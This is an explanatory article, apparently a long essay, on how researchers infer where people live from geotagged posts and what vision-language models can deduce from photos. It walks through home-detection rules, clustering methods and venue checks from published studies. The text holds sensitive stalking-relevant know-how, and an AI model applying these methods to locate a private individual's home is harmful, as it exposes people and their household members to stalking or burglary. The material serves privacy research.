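# Inferring Private Facts from Public Photos: Home Location from Geotags and What AI Models Read from Images

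## What does it mean to infer a private fact from harmless posts?

Inferring a private fact means working out something a person never stated from what they did state or show. In much of the research, that fact is where the person lives. Since about 2010, computer scientists have shown that a series of social media posts can reveal where someone lives even when none contains an address. More recently, they have shown that AI models can draw similar conclusions from the words and pictures themselves.

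Hanne, an invented person, posts photos of her breakfast, her cat and a half-marathon under a nickname. She has never written down her address, but one way to infer it is from coordinates. Her phone attached a latitude and longitude to forty of her posts. Fourteen of the forty points lie within fifty metres of each other, and most of those fourteen posts went up before eight in the morning or after nine at night. The other twenty-six are scattered over cafés, a running track and two holidays. Anyone could guess which spot is her home without looking at the pictures, and researchers have written algorithms that make this kind of guess.

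Now suppose Hanne switched the coordinates off. Her kitchen window still shows a tram line and a church tower, the recycling bin carries the name of the town, and a work pass hangs from a chair. Somebody who knows the town could narrow the kitchen's location to a few streets. A model that has learned what many towns look like could possibly do the same. Police can already buy a similar tool called Raven, which matches one interior photo to a specific home, according to *AI Company Lets Cops Pinpoint Specific Houses* (Cox, 2026).

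Each of Hanne's posts is harmless on its own. The privacy risk comes from aggregation, which means drawing a revealing conclusion from many items that each reveal little. Aggregation applies to pictures as well as coordinates. *Rethinking Visual Privacy* (2026) cites recent studies in which several images together gave a fuller profile of a person than one image did.

### Where the coordinates sit

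A geotag is a location attached to a post or photo. *State of the Geotags* (Tasse, Liu and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes a coordinate geotag, such as (48.858, 2.295), from a place tag, which is a name. A place tag can be as narrow as a building or as wide as a country, so a post from that same point could be tagged "Eiffel Tower", "Paris" or "France".

A camera writes EXIF metadata into the image file, recording the time, exposure, device and often the GPS coordinates. Most large platforms strip this data when a user uploads a picture. *Investigating Instagram*, a guide for investigators from Exposing the Invisible, quotes the technologist Harlo Holmes as saying that platforms did this mostly to save storage space and that privacy was a secondary concern. A platform that strips the EXIF data can still publish a geotag that the user, or an app acting on an old setting, added to the post.

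### Disclosure, memorisation and inference

Disclosure is the simple case: Hanne names her street in a post, or a friend does it for her.

A machine-learning model trains on an enormous body of text or images and sometimes retains a passage closely enough to repeat it word for word, which is called memorisation. *Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026) cites the standard example of GPT-2, an early language model that reproduced people's contact details from its training data. If an old running-club newsletter with Hanne's address was in a model's training data, the model might reproduce the address when asked.

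Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, give the example of an online comment complaining about a nasty intersection where the writer always gets stuck waiting for a "hook turn". The comment doesn't name a city, but GPT-4 deduced that the writer was in Melbourne, because drivers there are known for that manoeuvre. Staab and colleagues contrast this kind of inference, which can work on anything someone gives the model, with memorisation, which can expose only what was in the training data.

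The line between memorisation and inference is a bit blurrier than this suggests, since GPT-4 knew about hook turns only because of its training. The distinction depends on whether the fact *about the person* was in the training data. The answer also determines which remedy can work. Deleting the newsletter from the training set would deal with memorisation, but it wouldn't stop a model from inferring facts from Hanne's kitchen window. Researchers also have to design their experiments around this distinction, because a model that "locates" a famous photo may just be recalling the caption. *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?* (Postma and Ramalho, 2026), a test for the investigative outlet Bellingcat, therefore used 52 photos never published online.

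Researchers have studied memorisation far more than inference. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, which argues that the field has its priorities wrong, classified 1,322 AI privacy papers from 2016 to 2025. About 92% dealt with either leaks of training data or the security of users' chats, and less than 8% covered everything else, including the inference of personal facts. How much attention memorisation deserves is open to dispute. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) re-examined strings that earlier work had reported as memorised by Pythia-1B, a small open model. It found mostly licence text, code and predictable patterns, and no sensitive personal data. This gives some reason to doubt that most memorised text is dangerous, although the finding covers only one model and GPT-2 has leaked contact details.

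Attribute inference means deducing a personal fact, such as age, income or health, from accessible data that does not state it. *Who Can See Through You?* (2025) defines the term similarly. Home-location inference is the special case in which the fact is where someone lives. Older papers can use "attribute inference" differently. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation in language models, uses it to mean learning unknown details of records in a model's training data, which is closer to memorisation.

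Vision-language models take text and images, such as photographs, as input and answer in text. They convert the picture and the question into the same kind of numerical units and process both together. A single model can therefore read a shop sign, recognise a style of roof and use both in its answer.

### Who is guessing, and how to score the guess

Security researchers describe a threat by specifying an adversary, the person or organisation assumed to be making the inference, and the data, tools and skill that adversary has. *Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models* (Tömekçe, Vero and colleagues, 2024) assumes a weak adversary, who has photos that people posted online and can send questions to a model but cannot see inside it. A former partner who already knows Hanne's town is a much stronger adversary, and a result about one does not necessarily apply to the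 other.

Ground truth is the set of answers a study treats as correct when it scores a method, and its quality varies a lot. Postma and Ramalho could check each prediction against the place where the photo was taken. Staab and colleagues read Reddit profiles by hand and recorded what they judged each person's age, income and other attributes to be. The best model matched about 85% of those labels, but it may have been right about the people more or less often than that, because the readers could be wrong. *Do Vision-Language Models Respect Contextual Integrity in Location Disclosure?* (Yang, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) uses human annotators' judgements of how much location detail a model *ought* to reveal.

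The usual score for a location guess is error distance, the distance between the predicted and true locations. In the Bellingcat test, several models placed at least 10 of the 52 photos within one kilometre, and the best placed over half within 25 kilometres. An error of one kilometre is small enough for an adversary who wants to identify a town, but too large for one looking for a home in a city, where it leaves thousands of possibilities.

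For other attributes the thing to watch is the base rate, meaning how common a trait is before anyone considers evidence about the particular person. Tömekçe and colleagues show a dormitory room with a Green Bay Packers flag on the wall, from which GPT-4V, an early vision-language model, inferred that the occupant was likely from Wisconsin, the team's home state. How good is that inference? Some invented numbers help. Say that 2% of students nationally come from Wisconsin, that 10% of those hang up a Packers flag, and that 0.2% of everyone else does. Among 10,000 students there are 200 from Wisconsin, who own 20 flags, and 9,800 others, who also own about 20. So

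$$P(\text{Wisconsin} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{0.02 \times 0.10}{0.02 \times 0.10 + 0.98 \times 0.002} \approx 0.51$$

Although the flag is fifty times as common among Wisconsin students as among others, the probability that the guess is right is still close to 50%. At a college where 60% of students come from Wisconsin, the same flag would make it about 99%. A model's confident explanation ("I recognise the logo") is no evidence of which situation applies.

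### How the worry began

Public concern about geotags emerged in the summer of 2010, as smartphones that recorded location by default became common. In July, Ben Jackson of Mayhemic Labs told a hacker conference that he had sampled 2.5 million links to photos on Twitter and several photo-sharing sites and extracted coordinates from 65,000 of the pictures, according to *Why location privacy matters* (2010), an attendee's blog post.

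Friedland and Sommer's *Cybercasing the Joint*, which later papers keep citing, came out that August. Burglars "case" a building when they inspect it before robbing it, and "cybercasing" means doing this online with geotagged material. Friedland and Sommer first measured how common geotags were. Of 158 million pictures uploaded to Flickr in the first four months of 2010, about 4.3% had geotags, and they estimated 3% for YouTube videos. They also collected 68,729 images from four days of San Francisco Bay Area sale listings on the classified-ads site Craigslist, and 914 of them, or 1.3%, contained GPS coordinates. These percentages are small, but on sites with so many uploads they still amount to a lot of geotagged material.

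The researchers photographed a bicycle in front of a garage, as a seller might, and the iPhone's coordinates located the spot to within about a metre. A significant number of real Craigslist sellers had chosen anonymous email and left out their address, but their photos still revealed it. A reality-TV host's Twitter pictures revealed the locations of his studio, his home and his dog walks. In another experiment, a short script searched for people who had posted family videos near Berkeley, California, and had that same week posted videos from more than 1,000 miles away. It found 106 of these distant videos. The researchers examined one of the promising ones and found that its owner was in the Caribbean, had his real name in his profile and lived near Albany, a few miles from Berkeley.

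This work proves that such inference was possible and quick, since gathering the data for each video search took about fifteen minutes. It does not give a success rate. Friedland and Sommer did not verify the sellers' addresses, and they could not match the Caribbean traveller's videos to a single house because GPS is inaccurate indoors. Success rates came from later studies of home-location inference.

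The press covered the paper immediately. IAPP (2010), an association of privacy professionals, summarised a *New York Times* report in which Sommer warned that geotags and the text of posts reveal where people live and "when they are going to be away". By October, Privacy Rights Clearinghouse had repeated the warning to consumers in *Geotag, You're It!* (2010).

In *Children and Geotagged Images* (2011), Kuzma searched Flickr for family pictures in 50 of the wealthiest US zip codes and counted those that showed a child's face. One zip code yielded over thirty pictures of a single family's holiday gathering at a home. The paper reports an average of well over 100 pictures showing a child's face per area, but the rows of its table add up to 2,814, or about 56 per area, and two areas had none. Kuzma also did not check whether the children lived where the pictures were taken, so the study documents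 exposure but does not directly measure how often a stranger could find a child's home.

### Why people geotag

Most people would not knowingly publish their address, but some Twitter users did not realize they were sharing their exact location. Tasse and colleagues surveyed 78 active users who had posted exact coordinates. Nine did not know they geotagged at all. Twelve more had few privacy worries because they thought they were sharing only their city. The app had displayed something like "Pittsburgh, PA" while storing the precise point. Only 78 of 4,119 invited users replied, so the proportions are rough. Twitter changed the display in April 2015, when it made place tags the default, and coordinate geotags dropped sharply.

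Most geotagging was deliberate, however. In a second survey, Tasse and colleagues asked 400 people about their latest geotag. The most common motives were to show that they were somewhere special and to keep friends and family up to date. Only 11.9% of those geotags were in the person's home or neighbourhood, and 70% were at places the person went once a year or less. Tasse and colleagues call geotags "postcards, not ticket stubs", meaning that people choose to send them, mostly from unusual places. Finding someone's home from geotags can therefore be harder than Hanne's story suggests. Somebody who geotags only holidays and restaurants may leave no cluster at home, and a method that picks the most frequently tagged place can pick a favourite bar instead.

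### Why a home address is different

Many locations are useful to an adversary only briefly. In 2012 the software entrepreneur John McAfee, on the run from Belize, was arrested after the magazine *Vice* published a photo with its coordinates still in the file. That location was very useful, but only for a few days. A home's location stays useful for years, so a post that Hanne has forgotten can help an adversary as much as one from yesterday.

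Finding Hanne's home also reveals where Hanne's flatmate lives, even if the flatmate has no accounts. Kuzma's pictures likewise revealed where the children in them lived, and the children had no say in the upload.

Knowing where someone lives can also link their account to their name. Hanne's nickname protects her only while nobody can tie it to her, and many records list who lives at an address. Even a rough location helps. Staab and colleagues cite an older finding that a few attributes, such as location, gender and date of birth, are enough to single out half of the US population, and they note that someone could then find the name in public records such as voter rolls. Someone can also start with a known person and look for their account. Friedland and Sommer started from a rough idea of where a celebrity lived, in Beverly Hills, and found a Twitter account that the celebrity had never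 advertised.

These reasons apply whether the adversary starts with coordinates or with a photo of the view from a kitchen window. People also still seem unaware of the risk. Privacy International's *Nowhere to Hide?*, from February 2026, warns that most people do not know that AI tools can locate their photos after the GPS data is gone. Sommer said something similar about geotags in 2010. But a geotag records a measured position, and users can turn it off. A model guesses the location, sometimes badly, from visible details such as a church tower, which no setting can remove. The question is which lessons of the geotag studies also apply to models that read images.

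## How do geotagged posts reveal where someone lives?

Researchers inferred where people live from car journeys before they tried it with social media posts. For *Inference Attacks on Location Tracks*, Krumm (2007) lent GPS receivers to Microsoft employees and their adult relatives, who kept them on the dashboard for at least two weeks. The drivers also gave their home addresses in a survey, so Krumm could check each guess against independently reported addresses, which many later studies have lacked.

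Krumm tested four rules for guessing where someone lives on 172 drivers. The most accurate rule took the median of each driver's last stops of the day before 3 a.m., and half of its guesses fell within 60.7 metres of the driver's home. Weighting every recorded point by how long the car had stayed there did nearly as well, with a median error of 66.6 metres, and so did merging nearby stops and picking the largest group. The rule that Krumm calls the most principled did far worse. It used the drivers' real addresses to estimate when people tend to be home, then guessed from each driver's position at those hours, with a median error of 2,390 metres. One likely cause is the software that converted coordinates into street addresses, because it matched only 1.2% of the recorded points to the driver's own address, and almost everyone spends more of their time at home than that.

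Finding a driver's name from their home location was harder. Krumm looked up each guessed location in an online phone directory, and even the best rules produced the right name for only 9 of the 172 drivers, about 5%. Much of the problem was the directory, which listed only a third of the drivers at their true addresses. Also, 13% of the drivers lived in multi-unit buildings, where a parked car does not show which unit is theirs.

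A receiver in a car records a position every few seconds, so it also shows how long the car stayed put, whereas a geotagged post records only a single moment that the person chose. In *Our House, In The Middle Of Our Tweets*, Tasse, Sciuto and Hong (2016) tested three of Krumm's rules on the geotagged tweets of 195 people around Pittsburgh who had given their home addresses in a survey. The last-stop rule, applied to the last tweet of each day, had a median error of 350 metres, nearly six times Krumm's error with cars. The larger error isn't too surprising, since the last tweet of the day can come from a bar, while the car usually ends up at home.

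### Grouping points into places

Methods designed for posts mostly follow the same procedure. The researcher collects a person's geotagged posts, groups the coordinates into places, notes when the person posted from each place, and picks one as the home.

The way posts are grouped into places can affect accuracy more than the rule for choosing which place is home. Phone coordinates are often off by some metres, so posts from one home can appear to come from several buildings. The simplest fix is to lay a grid over the map and treat each square as a place, but the size of the squares matters. When Tasse, Sciuto and Hong used squares about a kilometre across and guessed the busiest one, they came within a kilometre of home for 63.1% of people but within 100 metres for only 1.5%. They then tried finding the busiest large square, discarding everything outside it, and repeating with smaller squares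 until they were about ten metres across. On the same tweets, this came within 100 metres of home for 54.4% of people.

A grid splits the posts from a home that lies on the line between two squares, and each half may then rank below a café in the middle of one square. Density-based clustering avoids this by joining any points that are close enough together, regardless of grid lines. But if A is near B and B is near C, all three end up in one cluster, so a string of posts along a street can become a single "place". The right distance for joining points also varies. Recalde, Sameen and colleagues (2026), in *Design and Validation of a Grid-based Home Detection via Stay-Time (GHOST) Software*, point out that settings that work in a dense city may fail in suburbs or the countryside.

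In 2019, Drakonakis, Ilia and colleagues, in *Please Forget Where I Was Last Summer*, started from postal addresses instead. Their software, LPAuditor, looks up an address for each geotagged tweet and groups tweets with the same address into a cluster. The researchers noticed that a home tends to show up as one big cluster with a few small ones next door, because the GPS reading was slightly off or the person tweeted while walking out of the door. LPAuditor therefore merges a small cluster into the dominant one nearby if their midpoints are no more than 50 metres apart. It always measures from the dominant cluster's midpoint, so repeated merges cannot keep extending the cluster along the street.

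### Choosing the home

Marek, an invented person, made 46 geotagged posts in a year. After grouping, they fall into four places.

| Place | Posts | Weekends with a post | Earliest to latest hour | Posts between 20:00 and 08:00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apartment | 14 | 9 | 07:00 to 00:30 | 6 |
| Office | 16 | 0 (weekdays only) | 08:30 to 18:00 | 0 |
| Café | 6 | 5 | 10:00 to 13:00 | 0 |
| Parent's house | 10 | 1 (four days in December) | 08:00 to 23:30 | 5 |

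The *most-visited rule* picks the place with the most posts as the person's home. For Marek, it wrongly picks the office, by 16 posts to 14. The rule uses the number of posts to measure time spent in a place, but Marek posts more when he is bored at work.

A *time-window rule* counts only posts from hours when most people are at home. Between 20:00 and 08:00, Marek has six posts from the apartment and five from the parent's house, so the rule correctly picks the apartment, but two more posts from the parent's house on Christmas Eve would have reversed the result. Narrowing the window to between midnight and 06:00 makes the rule even less reliable here, because it leaves only one post, made at 00:30.

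Treating someone's nighttime location as their home makes sense for continuous tracks. In *Establishing validated standards for Home and Work location Detection*, De Sojo, Lucchini and colleagues (2025) studied smartphone tracks and found about a 75% probability that people were at home between midnight and 6 a.m. But sleeping people don't post, so the most informative hours in a track are nearly empty in a posting history. The rule also assumes a conventional schedule. Recalde and colleagues warn that it can fail for night-shift workers and people with several residences.

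LPAuditor uses the *breadth rule*, which relies on people being at home at all sorts of times, whereas offices and cafés have opening hours. LPAuditor first shortlists the five clusters with activity on the most weekends, then chooses the one whose posts cover the widest range of hours. Marek's office has no weekend posts, so it is excluded. Posts from the café cover 3 hours, those from the parent's house 15.5 and those from the apartment 17.5, so the rule correctly picks the apartment.

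The margin is narrow, though. A single post from the parent's kitchen at 05:30 would stretch that cluster to 18 hours, and it would win instead. The weekend shortlist should exclude a place that Marek used for only four days, but a shortlist of five cannot exclude much when there are only four places. It is more useful on real accounts, since half of the most active Twitter users in the LPAuditor study had more than 140 clusters each.

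If Marek never posts from the apartment, the most-visited rule still picks the office. The time-window rule picks the parent's house, with five evening posts, and so does the breadth rule, with 15.5 hours. These last two rules agree on the wrong house despite their different rationales, so their agreement is weak evidence that the answer is right. Each rule finds the most home-like place among those Marek posted from, which no longer include his home. The error isn't visible in the output because the parent's house wins by a comfortable margin. It could also harm the parent if a stalker goes to the house.

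A method can reduce this kind of error by naming a home only when the evidence is strong enough. The algorithm of de Sojo and colleagues names a home only if one location accounts for a minimum share of a person's night hours. They tested it on smartphone tracks from people who had reported where they lived. With the minimum at 50%, it named no home for 4.3% of people and was correct for 92.9% of the rest. With the minimum at 90%, it named no home for 38.8% and was correct for 97.3% of the rest. Out of 100 people, the 50% setting correctly finds about 89 homes and the 90% setting about 60. Two older night-time rules, which nearly always name a home, were correct about 82% and 79% of the time. Someone mapping commuting patterns might want the 50% setting, while an adversary who plans to act on a single address has more reason to prefer the 90% setting.

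### The rules on real accounts

Drakonakis and colleagues compared LPAuditor with earlier rules on the same American Twitter users. They first read the users' tweets to determine where they lived, though this method has its own problems. One group had 1,004 people from the top 2% of users by number of geotagged tweets, and the other had 1,043 people with 10 to 250 geotagged tweets each. A guess counted as right only if it picked the correct cluster.

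| Rule | Frequent geotaggers | Occasional geotaggers |
|---|---|---|
| Most tweets, before merging | 72.3% | 67.8% |
| Most tweets from 20:00 to 08:00, before merging | 72.1% | 66.4% |
| Most tweets from midnight to 07:00, before merging | 69.3% | 54.7% |
| Breadth rule, before merging | 73.7% | 69.3% |
| Most tweets, after merging (calculated from the ranks of the homes) | at least 80.3% | at least 87.3% |
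| Breadth rule, after merging | 92.2% | 92.9% |

LPAuditor's full method, in the last row, does far better than the older rules, but the breadth rule accounts for only part of that lead. Before neighbouring clusters are merged, the breadth rule beats counting tweets by only about 1.5 percentage points. When tweets from one home are split over three neighbouring addresses, their hours are split too, and none of the three sets may look particularly broad.

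Drakonakis and colleagues did not test the most-visited rule on merged clusters, but they did report how each correctly identified home ranked by size among the person's clusters. The home was the largest cluster for 806 of the 926 frequent geotaggers whose homes LPAuditor found, and for 911 of the 969 occasional ones. Counting tweets would have found all of those homes too, which gives the minimums in the table. For occasional geotaggers, merging raises the share of homes the most-visited rule finds from 67.8% to at least 87.3%, and the breadth rule adds at most another 5.6 percentage points. For frequent geotaggers, the breadth rule may add as many as 12 points, perhaps because they have more places that could be mistaken for home.

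Marek is a useful example but not a typical one, because he posts more from his office than from his apartment. For most of these users, an adversary who grouped the posts properly could find the home by picking the largest cluster.

The midnight-to-07:00 window has the same weakness on real accounts as it does for Marek. It scores 3 points lower than counting all tweets for frequent geotaggers, but 13 points lower for occasional ones, presumably because so many of them have almost no tweets from those hours.

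Having few geotagged posts generally offers little protection. LPAuditor did slightly better on people with 10 to 250 geotagged tweets than on people with many hundreds. Tasse, Sciuto and Hong found a similar pattern when they limited their best method to each person's most recent evening and night-time tweets. It came within 100 metres of home for 57.0% of people using their last 1,000 tweets, 58.0% using the last ten, and 44.6% using only the last one. For phone tracks, Verma, Mittal and colleagues (2024) similarly concluded in *Comparison of home detection algorithms using smartphone GPS data* that continuity in time and space matters more for finding a home than the amount of data. A dozen posts spread over nine weekends can therefore reveal where someone lives better than a hundred from one holiday.

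Workplaces were much harder to identify than homes. LPAuditor ignores the cluster it has already labelled as home, finds the hours that recur on more than half of the active days in each remaining cluster, and discards clusters where daily activity too often exceeds ten hours. It then picks the one with activity in the most weeks. Unlike a fixed nine-to-five window, this method adapts to shift workers. Even so, among people whose workplaces the researchers had established, it found the workplace of only 55% of the 298 frequent geotaggers and 57.6% of the 92 occasional ones. Home clusters held 45% of people's tweets on average and work clusters only 8%, so a gym or a favourite coffee shop can easily be mistaken for a workplace. Before merging, LPAuditor's work rule performed worse than an older rule based on fixed working hours.

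Drakonakis and colleagues found 183 users who had not given a surname on their accounts. LPAuditor found the homes of 171 of them, and its rule worked as well on these users as on everyone else. The researchers chose not to try to identify anyone, and Krumm's experience with the phone directory suggests that a home does not always lead to a name.

Drakonakis and colleagues say their method locates people at the level of a postal address, but their experiment measured only whether LPAuditor chose the right cluster. They had no independently reported addresses to compare with the house numbers. They call earlier work on areas of about 10,000 square metres very coarse, yet a home cluster in their own data reached, on average, almost 60 metres from its midpoint, which is a circle of about 11,000 square metres. The address at the midpoint may well be right, because the midpoint of many scattered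 points is usually more accurate than any one of them.

### Letting the pictures help

None of these rules uses the content of the posts. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2014), in *Inferring Home Location from User's Photo Collections based on Visual Content*, asked whether what the photos show could help identify a user's home. They collected 47,793 public geotagged photos that 192 Flickr users in the San Francisco Bay Area and greater New York had posted over a year.

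The researchers divided both regions into squares of 100 by 100 metres and represented each square by its centre. The farthest that a home can be from the centre of its square is the distance to a corner:

$$\sqrt{50^2 + 50^2} \approx 70.7 \text{ metres}$$

so a guess that picks the correct square is never off by more than that. The 192 users had posted from 8,675 squares between them (counting a square once for each user who posted there), or about 45 each. A random guess would therefore be right only about 2% of the time.

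Zheng and colleagues used 40 numbers to describe the timing of each user's photos in each square. Twelve give the uploads by month and 24 the uploads by hour, as shares of all the user's uploads. The other four are the shares on weekdays and at weekends, and the number of different hours and months in which the user was active there. Several of these numbers separate homes from other places quite well. More than half of the homes had photos from at least three different months, compared with fewer than 10% of other places. Counting months in this way is a version of the breadth rule, which counts hours.

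The researchers trained a neural network to label each photo as "home" or "non-home". It was good at recognising sofas, tables and stoves, but it also labelled a photo of a discarded television on a street as "home". The researchers then scored each square by its share of the user's "home" photos. If the network labels ten of someone's photos as "home" and eight come from one square, that square scores 0.8. A final classifier combined this score with the 40 timing numbers.

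The combined method located the homes of 72% of users to within 70 metres and 79% to within one kilometre. At 70 metres, Zheng and colleagues report a relative improvement of 6% over the picture score alone (which implies about 68% of users), 12% over timing alone (about 64%) and 16% over picking the most-visited square (about 62%). The picture score is a single number describing what the photos show, yet at every distance tested it was more accurate than the 40 numbers describing when the user uploaded them.

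The timing of posts and the content of photos complement each other as evidence. If someone works late, the timing of their posts may make their office look like a home, but desks and whiteboards in the photos show that it is an office. A restaurant dinner can look like a dinner at home, but few people eat at the same restaurant at all hours. In one failure, the method misidentified a room with a light screen, probably the user's film or photo studio, as their home.

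Checking what the pictures show would also have ruled out Marek's office, which the most-visited rule chose as his home. It would not have helped much with the parent's house, which also has a kitchen and a sofa. Using the photos' timing might even have made matters worse, because nearly 30% of the home photos in the Flickr data came from December, and a classifier that learns this pattern will count Marek's Christmas visit as evidence that he lives there.

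In this experiment, the geotags supplied every candidate location, and the pictures only helped to choose among about 45 of them. A photo of a stove was useful because its coordinates were attached. The result therefore does not show that pictures alone reveal where a person lives. The study did not test whether the stove could be located without coordinates, which is a much harder problem.

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2015), in *Towards Lifestyle Understanding*, extended the work to 1,000 Flickr users in 14 American areas. In this larger sample, the number of active months follows the same pattern, and the December peak is smaller, at about 20% of home photos. The paper is a weaker replication of the accuracy results than it appears, because it repeats the earlier 79% and the same three margins of improvement, and still reports testing the photo classifier on 47,793 images, the size of the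 2014 collection.

### Who was in the tests

Two research groups inferred where users lived from their posts, without asking them. Zheng and colleagues searched Flickr for photos with tags such as "in kitchen", "in bed" and "family time", removed by hand those not taken at home, and treated the coordinates of the rest as the user's home. Drakonakis and colleagues searched for tweets with phrases like "I'm home". Two researchers then independently read the tweets in the clusters containing these tweets for further signs, such as a mention of having just showered, and dropped any user on whom they disagreed. The work took more than six weeks.

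The labelling was careful, but both studies included only people who had posted from home with a geotag and made it obvious that they were at home. Marek could not have been in either sample without his apartment posts. The experiments therefore test whether software can identify someone's home if they post from it. The success rate must be lower for a person picked at random from those who geotag, because some of them never post from home.

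The selection of users also inflates the measured accuracy of some methods more than others. Every user in the 2014 Flickr study had posted photos that a human could recognise as a home, and a classifier of home-like pictures should work best for such people. The advantage of pictures over timing might shrink or disappear among people who mostly photograph other things, such as food. Some labels could also be wrong. A photo tagged "family time" at a parent's house in December could be mislabelled as taken at home, which would make both the December peak and the method's accuracy look a little higher than they are.

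*Social media and mobility landscape* (2018), a study of the Chinese platform Weibo, shows how labels of this kind can distort timing. It counted a place as a user's home if the map listed it as residential and the user had checked in there on at least four days. The resulting daily rhythm mostly matched survey data, but the Weibo homes showed much less activity in the early morning. A rule trained on such labels reflects when people post from home rather than when they are there.

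To check for bias, Drakonakis and colleagues ran LPAuditor on 100 users from outside their labelled sample and read the tweets to see if the answers were right. They confirmed 89 of the homes and could not settle the other 11. For workplaces, they confirmed 45, found 30 wrong and could not settle 25. This is evidence that the high success rate for homes does not depend entirely on people who write "I'm home". But the test was not quite independent, because the researchers knew which cluster the software had chosen when they read the tweets. They also had unusually full location histories, since many of the tweets dated from before Twitter's 2015 switch to place tags.

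Tasse, Sciuto and Hong used the better test of asking people where they live. Their best method removed daytime tweets and automatic cross-posts from other apps, then narrowed the grid in stages. It came within 100 metres of home for 56.9% of people and within a kilometre for 79.0%. More than 10% of the participants had sent no geotagged tweets from within 100 metres of home, so no rule that chooses among a person's own posts could have located their homes that precisely.

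*Comparing methods for determining home and work locations from geotagged social media* also combined posts with home and work locations that users had reported in a survey. It tested a most-visited rule, a rule based on time frames, and a new method that draws an "activity space", an area based on all the places a user posts from. The most-visited rule worked better for homes, and the time frames worked better for workplaces. The study found lower precision than earlier work had reported. The activity space contained the user's workplace in 44.4% of cases but their home in only 25.3%, even though an area is easier to get right than a single point. This low rate for homes would be expected if people geotag mostly when they are out, as Tasse and colleagues found in their 2017 survey of why people geotag.

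Selecting people who post from home probably explains less than half of the gap between LPAuditor's 92% and the 57% from Pittsburgh. The gap is 35 percentage points, and only a bit more than 10% of the Pittsburgh participants had no tweets near home. Some of the rest comes from scoring. LPAuditor was scored on choosing the right cluster, whereas Tasse, Sciuto and Hong measured the distance to a postal address, so a GPS error could turn a correct choice into a miss. Recent moves also explain some of the gap. A quarter of the Pittsburgh participants had moved in the previous six months, and the method failed to locate 19 of these 49 people, mostly because they had not yet tweeted much from the new place. Drakonakis and colleagues labelled every home they could find in a person's history, including former ones, and 286 of their 1,004 frequent geotaggers had two or three homes.

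Asking people where they live still leaves some difficulties. Tasse, Sciuto and Hong asked students for their campus address, but many gave their family's. The researchers corrected 19 of these answers by reading where the students had tweeted about being home, which makes the test a little circular again. Three other participants moved between cities so often that "home" had no clear meaning. Surveys also tend to be small. Recalde and colleagues report an average error of 22.3 metres for their own algorithm on phone tracks, but that figure comes from its best settings and ten volunteers.

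Other studies use a looser standard for a correct guess, so their percentages are not comparable with these. *Assessment of User Home Location Geoinference Methods* (Harrison, 2015) reports an accuracy of over 86%, close to LPAuditor's, but it counts a guess as correct if it matches the location in the user's Twitter profile, which is often just the name of a city. Geotags can be poor evidence of residence even at a coarse scale. *The Geography and Importance of Localness in Geotagged Social Media*, by Johnson, Sengupta and colleagues, found that the common assumption that people post from the general area where they live holds in only about 75% of cases.

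The right figure for a given person depends mainly on whether they post from home. If they occasionally do, with coordinates attached, the 92% from LPAuditor is a fair estimate of the chance that software picks the right cluster. If an adversary knows only that someone geotags, the 57% within 100 metres is a better starting point. Even that may be too high, because Tasse, Sciuto and Hong recruited from the most prolific geotaggers in Pittsburgh.

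## What do the other places in a location history reveal?

Besides home and work, a posting history may contain clusters near a clinic, a place of worship or a strip club. To learn something about the person from such a cluster, an adversary has to *locate* the person and then *interpret* the place, which means working out what being there shows about them. A home is easy to interpret because people keep coming back to it at all hours, but a visit to a clinic usually leaves no such pattern.

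### Clinics, churches and clubs

Drakonakis and colleagues tried to automate both steps. LPAuditor looked up venues near each cluster's midpoint in the directory of Foursquare, a check-in app. It marked a cluster as potentially sensitive if a venue related to medicine, religion, or sex and nightlife lay within 25 metres of the midpoint. Of the 2,047 users whose homes the researchers had labelled by hand, 1,454 (71%) had at least one such cluster. The share was 93% among frequent geotaggers and 49% among occasional ones, who had posted from far fewer places.

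The 71% are known only to have tweeted near a sensitive location, although the paper's introduction describes them as having tweeted from one. The categories are also broad. Health venues, which account for 5,094 of the 6,483 clusters, include pharmacies, dentists and eye doctors as well as rehab centres and mental health offices.

The researchers therefore added two checks. One looks for telling words in the tweets. It scores each word by how distinctive it is of the cluster, then compares the three highest-scoring words with lists of medical, religious and sex or nightlife terms. In its simplest form the score is

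$$\text{uses of the word in the cluster} \times \ln\left(\frac{\text{all the user's clusters}}{\text{clusters that contain the word}}\right)$$

Marek, the invented user with four clusters, spends his weekend mornings at a café. Suppose it is next door to an addiction clinic. He writes "coffee" four times at the café but also uses the word in his other three clusters, so it scores 4 × ln(4/4) = 0. He writes "shot", as in espresso, three times at the café and nowhere else, so it scores 3 × ln(4/1) ≈ 4.2. LPAuditor's real word lists included "shot", and the word did cause false alarms.

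The word check flagged 545 clusters belonging to 400 users. Those users are 27.5% of the 1,454 who had a sensitive venue nearby, which is the figure the paper reports, and about 20% of all 2,047 users. When the researchers read the tweets, they confirmed 438 of the 545 clusters, so the share of users with a confirmed visit is probably somewhat below 27.5%. The confirmed clusters make up about 7% of the original 6,483.

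Many of the rest may be real visits that the users never mentioned. The paper reports that the check caught 94% of the clusters it should have, but the researchers looked for misses only among clusters containing a word from the lists, so a visit by someone who sat in a waiting room and tweeted about football would not count as a miss. Foursquare check-ins are a better guide to the visits the word check misses. They confirmed 105 of the sensitive clusters, of which the word check had flagged only 20.

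The other check ignores the tweets' text and looks for tweets from the same cluster on different days, or for a few hours' worth of tweets more than five minutes apart. The paper reports that this check places 29.5% of users at a sensitive location. It doesn't state the base, but the figure matches 4,684 of the 15,851 users in its two large samples, so it is not comparable with the 27.5%. Among the 2,047 labelled users, the same check flagged 896, or 44%.

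This check is not very demanding. About 67% of the sensitive clusters could not pass because they held a single tweet, but 30% of those in the labelled sample did pass, which must be nearly all of those that could. Marek's café also passes, because he posted from it on five different weekends. The check shows that someone spent time at a spot, but not which venue they entered. The paper gives no accuracy figure for it.

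Sex and nightlife venues make up about 9% of the clusters that passed the duration check in the labelled sample, but only 3% of the clusters that the researchers confirmed from what people wrote. Drakonakis and colleagues infer that people are reluctant to mention such places. That is plausible, but some of these visits may have been to ordinary bars, where people stay for hours and which tend to be on the same streets as strip clubs.

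### Why being nearby proves little

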